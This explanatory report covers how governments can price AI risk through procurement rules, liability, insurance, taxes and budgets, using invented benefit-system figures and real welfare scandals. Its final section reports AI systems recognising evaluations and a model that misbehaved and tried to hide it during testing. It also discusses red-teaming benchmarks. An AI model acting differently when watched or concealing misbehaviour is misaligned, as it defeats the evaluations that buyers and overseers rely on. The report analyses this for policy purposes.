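# Pricing AI risk in government purchasing, insurance and budgets

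## What it means to price AI risk, and what governments can use to do it

Pricing AI risk means putting a monetary cost on the harm an artificial intelligence (AI) system may do, so that the firms that build, sell and use the system weigh that harm when they decide how safe to make it. To do this, governments can refuse to buy from suppliers that fail a safety requirement, or choose a safer system over a cheaper one. They can make suppliers pay for damage after it happens, or charge them in advance according to the risk they create. They can also set money aside for losses that would otherwise fall on taxpayers without warning.

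### Why ordinary prices leave out part of the risk

A supplier that spends $1M making its AI system safer pays the full cost, but much of the benefit goes to other people. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) treats this as the main market failure in AI: developers and their customers capture most of the gains from more capable systems, while third parties who never agreed to the risk bear most of it.

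Economists call such harm an external cost, meaning that it falls on people other than the buyer and seller and so is missing from the price. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives an example from Ohio. The utility AEP Ohio told residential customers, who were not party to any sale of computing power, to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of rising demand from data centres.

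The same gap can arise when a government buys software. In a hypothetical purchase, an agency wants an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human help) to decide 1,000,000 benefit claims a year. It must choose between System A at $10.0M a year and System B at $12.0M. If B costs more because its supplier works harder to prevent wrongful refusals, the agency pays the extra $2.0M and the claimants get most of the benefit. An official who compares only prices will buy A.

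In simple cases, suppliers take the right amount of care if they must pay for the harm they cause. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell 2008) sets out the standard model. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and *h* the harm. The best level of care for society minimizes the total *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. A firm that must pay *h* after every accident faces the same total, so it chooses that level without being told to.

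The model fails when a firm lacks the money to pay for the harm it might cause. Such a firm is called judgment-proof, and it has no reason to fear the part of the harm it cannot pay for. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 of assets who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person treats an accident as a loss of $30,000 and minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × 30,000. They stop spending on care once another dollar would remove less than about $3.33 of expected harm, although society would gain from any dollar that removes more than $1.

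Low assets also distort a firm's decision about whether to enter a risky business. An electric utility worth $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the utility can lose only $100 million. Such firms also won't reliably buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover, 70% of the premium would go toward losses that other people would otherwise have borne.

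Insurance can create moral hazard, a weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. In Shavell's example, an insurer that cannot tell how well a utility trains its nuclear operators cannot reward good training with a lower premium, so the utility has less reason to train them well. If the insurer can check a precaution cheaply, as with an installed safety device, it can tie the premium to that precaution and restore the incentive. Much of what makes an AI system safe, such as how thoroughly its developer tests it and how closely staff watch it, seems hard for an insurer to check, as training is.

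Charging firms for the full cost of their own accidents also fails to reward them for safety research that prevents accidents elsewhere. Weil points out that this research is a public good, since rivals can use a finding without using it up and the firm that made it can hardly keep it secret. Weil suggests funding it through prizes and other public subsidies.

### The government as buyer, rule-maker and bearer of last resort

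As a buyer, a government can set terms without passing a law for the whole economy. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) cite the United States military, which they describe as the world's largest single customer, with an annual budget of $916 billion. Its purchasing rules shape what suppliers build, including foreign suppliers that want its contracts. They concede that demanding rules keep some firms out and may reduce competition. A government also has less influence over firms that do not need its business.

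A government can use liability and tax rules to influence firms that never bid for its contracts. It can decide who pays when an AI system causes harm, tax an activity or subsidise a precaution. These rules apply mostly within its borders. Weil warns that development may move to countries with weaker rules, and that victims may struggle to collect from a foreign developer with few assets where the injury took place.

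Finally, a government bears losses that nobody else can pay, either because it has promised to cover losses above what private parties can pay (a government backstop) or because it cannot leave the victims without help. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, uses the term "charity hazard" for the effect on the behaviour of a firm that expects a bailout or subsidy to limit its losses. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk and so has a stake in the case for insurance, but the mechanism is the same as in moral hazard, with the taxpayer in the insurer's place. If a government charges nothing in advance for this protection, the riskiest firms get the most help.

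These positions overlap when an agency runs an AI system itself. Weil argues that liability has little effect on government bodies because the law shields many of them from suit and officials respond more to political incentives than to financial ones. Fear of a lawsuit might lead a private insurer to choose the safer claims system, but the benefits agency needs some other reason to spend the extra $2.0M, such as a purchasing rule or a charge against its own budget.

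### The instruments compared

The table lists the main instruments. Expected loss is the probability of each harm multiplied by its cost, summed over all the harms considered. A liability cap is a contractual or legal limit on what a supplier must pay after harm.

| Instrument | Who pays | When | What someone must measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry condition: a requirement that a supplier must meet before it may sell to the government | The supplier, which may pass the cost on in its price | Before the sale | Whether the supplier meets the requirement |
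| Bid scoring: a published rule that combines price and quality, including safety, to choose the winner | The agency, when a safer and dearer bid wins | At the award of the contract | How much safer one bid is than another |
| Liability and insurance | The supplier, up to its assets or its liability cap; an insurer, in return for a premium | After harm; premiums fall due beforehand | The harm and its cause; for premiums, the supplier's care |
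| Public charge | The supplier or operator, with riskier firms paying more | At regular intervals, before any harm | The expected loss that each payer creates |
| Tax or tax credit | The taxed firm; for a credit, taxpayers in general | When tax falls due | The taxed activity, or the money a firm spends on safety |
| Budget rule: a rule on recording and funding a cost that may arise later | The agency or the finance ministry | When the government takes on the risk | The probability and size of the future payment |

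The timing of payment matters most for a severe incident, a rare event whose cost far exceeds the value of the contract. Liability works only if the firm still has assets worth nearly as much as the harm it caused. Shavell notes that regulation, and taxes based on expected harm, avoid this problem because they take effect before anything goes wrong. But they require authorities to inspect or assess every firm, including the many that would never have caused an accident. Liability costs nothing to administer until harm occurs, but is expensive after that. Several estimates put legal and other costs at a dollar or more for each dollar that reaches a victim.

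Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what administration costs. In the benefits purchase, the supplier probably knows its system better than the agency does, which favours liability. But regulation is favoured by the fact that a lawsuit may cost a claimant more than the small payment they wrongly lost, and that the harm from a failure across all 1,000,000 claims could exceed what the supplier owns. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, shows formally that neither method is necessarily better and that using both is generally an advantage, because the regulator lacks information and liability deters less when firms can escape suit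 or cannot pay.

### Fixed requirements and prices

Entry conditions set a level of safety but not the cost of reaching it, while charges and taxes set the cost of being unsafe and let firms choose how safe to be. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Weitzman worked out when each approach does better.

In his model a planner wants some amount *q* of a good thing, such as clean air, which brings benefits *B*(*q*) and costs *C*(*q*). If the planner knew both curves, ordering the right amount and naming the right price would give the same result. The planner does not know the cost curve, though, and the firms eventually discover it. If the planner orders an amount, the firms deliver it even when it proves absurdly expensive. If the planner names a price, the firms stop where a further unit would cost more than the price, and this may leave far too little of the good thing. Weitzman's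 measure of the advantage of a price over an order is

Δ = σ²(*B*″ + *C*″) / 2(*C*″)²

Here σ² is the planner's uncertainty about marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), *C*″ is how fast marginal cost rises, and *B*″, a negative number, is how fast marginal benefit falls. A price works better when Δ is positive, and a fixed amount works better when Δ is negative. With invented values of σ² = 4 and *C*″ = 1, Δ is −4 if marginal benefit falls quickly (*B*″ = −3) and 1.5 if it falls slowly (*B*″ = −0.25).

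A fixed limit is better where harm rises steeply past some threshold. Weitzman's examples are a river that becomes unfit for swimming at a certain level of pollution, and a rescue that ends in disaster if too few aircraft are sent. A price is better where each further unit does about the same harm as the last. Newell and Pizer's *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* finds that a price on greenhouse gases, which do their damage as they accumulate, brings several times the expected net benefits of a quantity limit.

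In the formula, uncertainty about the cost of compliance, σ², only multiplies whichever advantage already exists, so the common claim that such uncertainty favours a price is too broad. A price does gain an advantage when many firms have costs that differ independently, because it leads those with low costs to do more and those with high costs to do less, and the regulator need not know which is which. This benefit may be smaller for AI than the number of suppliers suggests. Tomei and colleagues note that many products share the same underlying models, and firms that build on one model are likely to face similar costs in making it safe.

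In *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, Kaplow and Shavell (2002) argue that limits have no general advantage over taxes. They say Weitzman's case for limits depends on a tax with one fixed rate, whereas a tax rate can rise as steeply as the harm does. A limit is a crude tax schedule, zero up to the permitted level and prohibitive beyond it, so a schedule that follows expected harm will do better. This is true even when the size of the harm is uncertain, provided the tax equals the expected harm. Weitzman had acknowledged that theory gives no reason to exclude such schedules; he left them out because single prices and quantities are simple and familiar.

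Kaplow and Shavell have the stronger theoretical argument, but their tax needs a schedule of expected harm. Baumol and Oates (1971) had already observed, in *The use of standards and prices for environment protection*, that the damage on which a corrective tax should be based is usually hard to measure. Faivre and Cen describe the technology for auditing and evaluating AI as still nascent. Weitzman noted that a price starts at a disadvantage where a pass-or-fail check is cheap but continuous measurement is expensive. For example, it is hard to meter the pollution that seeps from an open-pit mine but fairly easy to see whether the operator has installed the right equipment.

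Governments could combine an entry condition with bid scoring when they buy AI. The entry condition can guard against severe incidents, where harm rises steeply and a yes-or-no test may be all that anyone can manage. Bid scoring can then reward safety beyond what the condition requires. Kaplow and Shavell credit earlier work by Roberts and Spence with showing that a fixed tax rate combined with a limit does better than either alone.

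### The case for incentives, and its limits

Some writers want governments to rely on incentives well before they turn to mandates. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, proposes rewards such as tax credits for safety research, preference in government purchasing and public honours. He wrote in April 2026 that Washington had little appetite for mandates, and that rewards avoid the charge of slowing American firms down. That argument would weaken if the political mood changed. His other main argument, that nobody yet knows what to require, would still hold. AI has no equivalent of the three-point seat belt, which legislators could simply order every manufacturer to fit. Paying firms to look for an equivalent may produce the knowledge needed for a later mandate.

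Tomei and colleagues make a related case for insurance, auditing, purchasing standards and investors' own checks, which are self-enforcing because a firm that ignores them loses money. They describe commercial property owners who fitted new roofs and made other improvements in response to higher insurance premiums. They also worry that uniform rules could harm small firms, citing research in which a 200% rise in compliance costs could turn a start-up's operating margin from 13% to −7%.

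As evidence for voluntary schemes, Arbel cites the Voluntary Protection Programs of the US workplace safety regulator, whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. But employers apply to join, and careful employers are the most likely to apply, so it is unclear from this figure how much of the difference the programmes caused. Arbel also grants that auditors may struggle to tell safety spending from spending on capability, and that rewards alone may not bring every firm up to a high standard. Governments may well be most worried about the firms that ignore the rewards.

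Tomei and colleagues value an AI investment as *E*(*X*) − λσ(*X*), the expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty, scaled by the investor's dislike of risk. A further weakness of this formula is that *E*(*X*) is the private return, which, as they say, leaves out harm to others unless someone deliberately includes it. So better information helps investors and buyers avoid their own losses, but it doesn't help the benefit claimant until a contract, a court or a tax makes the claimant's loss a cost to the supplier or the agency. Tomei and colleagues therefore do not claim that market forces alone can protect the public.

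The deeper objection is that pricing a harm lets anyone willing to pay cause it. Faivre and Cen, who favour taxing AI in many cases, say that harms to rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, may be poor candidates for taxation. An economist can reply that a ban is only a very high price, but the dispute is then about whether a given harm has a finite price. Late decisions on benefit claims plausibly do, and an agency can reasonably weigh a day's delay against the cost of a faster system. But if System A refused valid claims more often from one ethnic group, its $2.0M price advantage should not count in its favour, and an entry condition should keep it out of the competition.

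## Estimating the expected loss in money

To price an AI system's risk, an official first needs to estimate the system's expected loss for a year. The official lists the ways the system could cause harm, estimates how many times a year each will happen and what it will cost each time, multiplies the two figures, and sums the results. The official then adds a margin because the estimates may be wrong.

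Suppose the two systems in the invented benefits purchase can cause two kinds of harm. A routine error is a wrongly decided claim, which costs $1,000 on average. A severe incident, such as a fault that stops payments to every claimant for weeks, costs $150M. System A gets 0.4% of its 1,000,000 claims wrong and has a 2% chance of a severe incident each year. Both rates are half as high for System B.

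| Invented figures, per year | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine errors | 4,000 × $1,000 = $4.0M | 2,000 × $1,000 = $2.0M |
| Severe incident | 2% × $150M = $3.0M | 1% × $150M = $1.5M |
| Expected loss | $7.0M | $3.5M |
| Price | $10.0M | $12.0M |
| Price plus expected loss | $17.0M | $15.5M |

B is $1.5M a year cheaper once the agency counts the expected loss, and it stays cheaper as long as a wrong decision costs more than $250. The entire $1.5M comes from B's lower chance of a severe incident. If safety evaluations could not show that this chance is lower, B's savings on routine errors would exactly equal its extra $2.0M cost.

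The margin matters most for the severe incident, because nobody will have watched either system for long enough to know its true rate. Suppose the official's best guess for A is 2%, but the true rate is equally likely to be 2%, ten times lower (0.2%) or ten times higher (20%). The average is 7.4%, so A's expected loss from severe incidents is $11.1M instead of $3.0M. The same calculation raises B's from $1.5M to $5.55M. Uncertainty about the rate of a rare event raises its expected loss, because the higher possible rates increase the average by more than the lower ones reduce it. The factor of ten is a judgment, so an agency would do well to publish it and apply it to every bidder.

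### Loss to the treasury and loss to society

An official who made the same calculation but counted only what the government pays would buy A instead. When the agency wrongly refuses a valid claim, the treasury keeps the money, so accounts limited to government spending show a saving. Suppose that $200 of the $1,000 cost of an error is the agency's own expense in handling the appeal, and the claimant bears the other $800 in hardship and lost time. B's advantage on routine errors then falls from $2.0M to $0.4M. Even if the treasury had to pay the full cost of any severe incident, B would save it only $1.9M a year, less than the $2.0M difference in price.

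Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the government ran between 2016 and 2019, looked for welfare recipients who had been overpaid. It compared the income they had reported with an average worked out from tax records, and sent debt notices to those whose figures did not match. According to AAP's *robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*, the government planned to save A$4.7 billion but saved A$406 million, after wrongfully recovering more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra* quotes the royal commission's estimate that the scheme cost A$971.391 million to run, suspend and wind back, a net cost of about A$565 million after the savings.

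That figure predates the latest settlement. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records that the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, on top of about A$112 million distributed in 2022. The government will also pay A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million to administer the settlement. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* puts total repayment and compensation at A$2.4 billion. It also says robodebt recovered A$1.76 billion, which conflicts with AAP's figure. AAP's figure is easier to reconcile with TRT World's own report that the government agreed in 2020 to pay about A$720 million of unlawfully claimed debts.

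The loss to society consists of the distress, the time spent fighting false debts, the administrative work and the deaths. None of the totals above measures that loss, because refunds and compensation move money without destroying wealth. A refund returns money that the government should never have taken, and compensation moves money from taxpayers to victims. Counting both the compensation and the suffering it pays for would count the same harm twice. The government inquiry linked the scheme to at least three suicides. US agencies value the prevention of one death at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, and at that rate three deaths would add about $30 million to the estimate.

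The Dutch childcare benefits affair cost far more. The tax authority used a risk-scoring model to choose some of the applications it examined, and it wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay large sums. The budget for putting things right is €11.3 billion, according to a government answer published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate. According to the *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), an official progress report, this work aims to recognise the injustice, compensate parents for mistakes and damage, and help families recover. Parents receive at least €30,000. The Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house, records a question about how many of these payments exceed the damage actually done, so a payout can overstate harm as well as understate it.

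Robodebt relied on a simple averaging rule, and the Dutch model came before today's language models, so neither affair involved modern AI. Both are still useful for estimating cost, because the damage came from applying a bad decision rule to many people who could not easily contest it, and an AI agent could do that too. They suggest the invented figures are low. According to the Australian broadcaster SBS, about 125,000 registered claimants will share the A$475 million. That is roughly A$3,800 each, compared with the invented $1,000. The invented severe incident costs $150M, which is also far less than either affair.

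Cases like Robodebt show almost nothing about how often such schemes fail. An official would need to know how many similar schemes ran without disaster, and nobody keeps a list of those. The bills also arrive late. Gordon Legal, the law firm that the court appointed to administer the Robodebt settlement, expects individually assessed payments to begin only in mid-2028, nearly nine years after a court found the scheme unlawful.

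### AI incidents as loss data

Records of harm from AI itself are newer and sparser. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring AI agents with contributors from insurers, universities and AI developers, describes a rise in the worst losses. In 2022 the notable case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025 a Minnesota solar company was suing Google, alleging that false statements by Google's AI search feature had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have since brought a growing number of wrongful-death suits, each of which might settle for millions.

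The 2026 events that worry insurers most may have produced no insurance claims. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can, on its own, find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic at first restricted access so that defenders could repair their software. The announcement showed that a very large loss had become possible, but it gave insurers no actual costs from which to estimate the size of that loss, and no count of similar models that had caused no trouble.

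An incident record is useful for pricing only if it includes the cost of the harm and the amount of use during which it occurred. Trout and colleagues note that public databases rarely give costs. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where several of the report's contributors work, built an index of incidents relative to use, aiming for something like deaths per mile driven in road safety. The company insures AI, so it gains if the risk looks manageable.

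The incident side of the index averages four series: press-reported incidents, lawsuits, and enforcement figures from OpenAI and from Anthropic, such as banned accounts. The usage side combines user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, the volume of text models processed, and business spending on access to models, which counts double. With 2023 set at 1, incidents reached 3.77 in 2025 and use reached 19.26, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. When any single series is removed, the 2025 ratio is still between 11.2% and 30.9% of its 2023 level.

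The report lists several weaknesses in the index. It has only three yearly data points, some 2023 figures are missing, and the incident series combine actual harm, attempts that a company blocked, and allegations that no court has tested. Press attention inflates the incident count, while businesses have reason not to disclose their failures. Better detection leads companies to report more violations even if behaviour has not changed. The usage figures mostly reflect consumers, although the report is mainly about businesses.

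The most closely matched comparison also shows the smallest improvement. OpenAI's enforcement actions grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions per message fell by only about 12%. Improved detection may partly explain why the fall was so small, as the report suggests. But the steepest falls come from comparing press reports or lawsuits with business spending, which grew 25-fold, and many firms that suffer a failure would rather not publicise it.

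Even a perfect index of this kind would count every incident equally, whatever its cost. If the average incident became five times as costly over the same two years, the expected loss per unit of use would be about the same as at the start. The index gives a benefits agency weak evidence that AI systems in general are going wrong less often, and no evidence about System A.

### How insurers turn an estimate into a price

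Insurers have to quote a premium even when the data are poor. Trout and colleagues propose this outline:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system features × sector × correlated-loss loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss. Severity is the cost of an incident, probability is the chance of one per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. Insurers usually estimate exposure from a firm's revenue or staff numbers. The report proposes that they measure AI use directly, as some motor insurers record how far and how well a customer drives. Exposure is easier for a government buyer to estimate, since a benefits agency, for example, already knows how many claims it will process.

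The other terms adjust the result. System features include safeguards, such as a design that keeps untrusted text from controlling an agent's actions. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering reports, and cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security. The sector term reflects the stakes in the field where the system is used, so an agent that gives financial advice costs more to insure than one that counts inventory.

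With invented values of 1.2 for the sector, 1.25 for correlated losses and a 10% profit margin, System A's expected loss of $7.0M becomes a premium of about $11.7M. System B's premium, after a further 10% discount for its safeguards, would be $5.25M. The premiums differ by $6.4M, although the expected losses differ by only $3.5M. Part of that extra gap may be an error, because the discount counts B's safeguards twice if they are the reason for its lower failure rates.

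Correlated loss means that one cause produces many claims at once. Three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments, so a defect in one company's model could affect a large share of users. Suppose ten agencies each run a system with System A's 2% annual chance of a $150M incident. Their combined expected loss is $30M a year whether or not the systems share a model. Ten failures in one year are practically impossible if the systems fail independently, but if they all depend on the same flawed model, there is a 2% chance of losing $1.5 billion in a single year. An insurer must hold capital against that loss and charge for doing so. A finance ministry that reviews each agency's contract separately will miss the risk of a combined loss.

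Insurers normally estimate the probability of a loss from past claims, but these are a poor guide when the product changes quickly. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of task an agent can complete unaided doubles about every four months. At that pace, task length grows eightfold during a one-year policy, and a supplier may replace the underlying model more than once before the first claims are settled. Industry averages also hide differences between systems, since two products built on the same model can fail at very different rates if their safeguards differ.

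The report proposes filling the gap with tests. Performance evaluations run the system on realistic tasks to see how often it fails. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to break the system to see how bad a failure could be. Both describe the current system, so an agency relying on them would need to repeat them and redo its expected-loss estimate whenever the supplier changed the model.

Insurers can sometimes price a risk accurately with little data. According to the report, nuclear insurers had done so by the 1970s, after very few accidents. But reactors stay much the same for decades, and engineers can study how one might fail. The report estimates that the cycle of building, using and learning from an AI agent takes about eight months, compared with about 50 years for a nuclear plant. A shorter cycle lets insurers learn faster, but what they learn also goes out of date faster.

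### When the worst case dominates the sum

All of these methods assume that the possible losses add up to a usable number, which may not be true for some risks. Suppose the chance of a loss above *L* million dollars is 1/*L*, so that losses ten times larger are ten times rarer. Losses between $1M and $10M then contribute about $2.3M to the expected loss, as do losses between $10M and $100M and every further tenfold step. The expected loss is about $7M if the official ignores everything above $1 billion, about $14M if the limit is $1 trillion, and infinite if there is no limit.

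A loss distribution has a fat tail when very large losses are too common to ignore. Trout and colleagues warn that losses from AI agents could become fat-tailed if nobody controls the worst cases. Insurance normally works by pooling many small risks. When one loss can exceed all the others in the pool combined, each new policy adds more catastrophic risk than its premium can cover.

Weitzman's comparison of prices and fixed limits dealt with ordinary pollution, but his *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) deals with catastrophes. The variability of an unfamiliar risk can only be inferred from a limited record. A careful analyst must therefore average over all the possibilities, including those in which the risk varies far more than the record suggests. The average has a fat tail even when each possibility alone has a thin one. Weitzman also assumes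 that a further loss reduces wellbeing more when people are poorer, and that this effect grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero. Combined with the fat tail, this assumption makes the expected loss of wellbeing infinite, so society should apparently pay almost anything to avoid the risk.

Weitzman concluded that the analyst must decide how bad the worst case can be, and that this decision may affect the answer more than the data do. He did not think society should spend everything it has. The economist William Nordhaus objected that the infinite result needs special assumptions about how fat the tail is and about the value of consumption near zero. Even if Nordhaus is right, a finite estimate can still depend mostly on the largest loss the analyst chose to include, as it does in the invented example.

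Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, avoids an infinite answer by setting a finite cost for the worst case in advance. He treats extinction as the loss of each living person's remaining life, which he values at $10 million per person, in line with US government practice. That is about 180 times the average American's yearly consumption.

The model imagines a society with income *y* that can spend *x* on lowering a one-time risk of extinction. The probability of extinction, δ(*x*), falls as spending rises. Society chooses *x* to maximise

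*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − δ(*x*))β*V*

Here *u* is the wellbeing people get from what they consume now, *V* is the value of their future lives, and β discounts that future. At the best level of spending, the last dollar costs as much in present consumption as it adds in expected future life. If *s* is the share of income spent, this condition becomes

*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *v*

where η is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more, δ is the risk that remains, and *v* is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. With the cautious values that Jones tries first, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

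His main estimate is more detailed. It assumes a 1% risk that comes after ten years and gives no weight to future generations. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of that removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years. It falls to 8.3% if the risk is half as large, and to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable. Counting one future generation the size of today's population raises it to 29.5%, which illustrates Weitzman's point that the answer depends on the value placed on the worst case.

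Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, including an extinction risk between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 65.1% of runs it was worth spending at least 1%, but in 33.1% the best amount was zero, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. With a risk of 0.1% and the other main assumptions unchanged, the best amount is zero.

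The weakest input is the effect of spending. Governments have long experience of valuing lives, but no one has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars of safety research removes, so Jones uses a range from no effect to almost complete success. The 1% risk is also an assumption. The median answer in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers was higher, at 5% or 10%, but respondents to such surveys are rarely rewarded for accuracy, and some economists propose paying experts in ways that reward it. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones does not claim to know the exact figure.

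The model also assumes a single society that pays for its own safety. A real government would bear the full cost of its programme while other countries shared the benefit, so each government has a reason to spend less than the recommended amount and hope that others spend more. The result is useful for national budgets rather than individual purchases, because an agency choosing between two benefits systems cannot estimate how much either adds to the risk of extinction.

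## Measuring which systems are safer

System B's advantage in the invented purchase rests on the claims that it gets half as many benefit decisions wrong as System A and is half as likely to suffer a severe incident. To reward safety through price, a buyer needs evidence for such claims that distinguishes a supplier that has done the work from one that only says it has. The agency could check the rate of wrong decisions with a few weeks of testing, but the likelihood of a severe incident is much harder to check.

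### What each kind of evidence can show

A safety evaluation tests how an AI system behaves to provide evidence of how likely it is to cause harm. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks are cheap to run and their scores are easy to compare, but the buyer's tasks may differ from the benchmark's. *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* (Royall, 2025) draws on nearly 30 trials that Royall's team ran for the City of San Antonio. Classification software trained on closed campuses in Midwestern cities often failed when San Antonio tried it in the field.

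Red teaming can prove that a system has a weakness, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the system is safe, because the testers may have lacked time or skill. Results from different teams are also hard to compare. Royall mentions JailbreakBench, a public collection of attack prompts with a common scoring method. It solves the comparison problem, but because the prompts are public, a supplier can train its system to resist them and leave it open to new attacks.

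Management standards such as ISO 42001 describe how an organisation should assign responsibility for AI and track its risks. A supplier can follow such a standard carefully and still sell a system that makes many mistakes. Outsiders may also overrate how well organisations manage AI risk. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different people and different questions, so the gap only suggests that underwriters are too generous.

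In an audit, an outsider checks whether a supplier meets a stated requirement. This is more credible than the supplier's word, but passing is weak evidence of safety if the requirement is weak. Royall points out that when cities buy water treatment chemicals or emergency equipment, independent laboratories have already tested the products against clear performance standards. AI had no equivalent when she wrote in September 2025.

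A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Nicolai proposed in a 2024 course project that governments should ask for one when they buy AI. The supplier of a claims system might argue that no software fault could stop every payment, because a human must approve any change that affects more than 1,000 claimants. The supplier would then have to show that the approval step works. Safety cases are valuable for severe incidents because they can address disasters that have never happened. But the supplier writes the argument, one false assumption can invalidate it, and the buyer needs staff who can find the flaw. Comparing two safety cases also doesn't give an official a dollar value for the difference in risk.

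Incident records show the harm that systems cause in actual use, but they accumulate slowly, and better detection can raise the count even when harm hasn't increased. Trout and colleagues want governments to require disclosure of severe AI incidents and to set up a voluntary, anonymous database for the rest, like the one NASA runs for aviation.

### How much testing a claim of safety needs

Suppose a system passes *n* independent tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately

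*p* = 3/*n*

If a system makes no errors in 1,000 tests, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 wrong decisions in 1,000,000 claims. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests with no errors. If there is one error, the number of tests needed rises to about 474,000.

The tests must also be independent. A supplier could produce 300,000 test claims by changing the names and dates in 300 templates, but a system that mishandles one version of a template would probably mishandle the others. Such a set may provide little more evidence than 300 tests.

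Comparing two systems requires a different calculation. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be their failure rates. The number of trials needed for each system is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the assumed size. With routine error rates of 0.4% for System A and 0.2% for System B, the test needs about 11,700 claims for each system, which is manageable for an agency that decides 1,000,000 claims a year.

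If one system has a 2% chance of a severe incident each year and another has a 1% chance, an agency would need about 2,300 years of operation from each to tell which is safer. If a separate group of 50 agencies ran each system, collecting that much data would take 46 years. It would take even longer if a defect in a shared model could affect many agencies at once, because their records would not be independent. Even showing that one system's rate is below 2% takes about 150 years of operation without a severe incident.

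A safety case can reduce the problem by splitting a severe incident into steps. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a dangerous software update arrives in 10% of years and that B's safeguards miss one such update in ten. The chance of an incident is then 1% a year. Testers can simulate dangerous updates, and if the safeguards catch about 30 in a row, that shows with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 10%. But the simulated faults must resemble real ones, and the estimate of how often dangerous updates arrive still needs separate support. Splitting the estimate into steps makes the 1% figure easier to challenge than a supplier's bare assertion.

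### When scores mislead

Even a large test can measure the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues used standard tests to give each of dozens of AI models a single capability score, then compared these scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Results on many of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. A developer could therefore make a model more capable and present its higher safety scores as progress without doing any additional safety work. One of the benchmarks that tracked capability was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Royall lists it among the promising tools for public buyers.

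Trout and colleagues report that scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty have kept rising with each generation of models, while reliability has improved more slowly than capability.

Whether this matters to a buyer depends on the harm. A more capable model may read a claimant's documents more accurately, and the claimant benefits whatever the reason, so for routine errors an agency should simply count the mistakes. In severe incidents, a more capable agent can do more damage, so the agency could compare each system's safety score with the usual score for equally capable models.

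A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model did much better than chance, but not as well as people. Both models and people did better on transcripts of an agent carrying out a task, and the benefits agency wants to buy an agent of this kind.

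METR (2026), a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, observed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in which the model misbehaved and tried to hide it. METR was somewhat reassured that this behaviour was easy to see, because it suggested that OpenAI could catch worse behaviour too. If a later model showed much less of it, METR could become more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. An agency that pays for fewer observed violations therefore risks paying for models that are better at hiding them.

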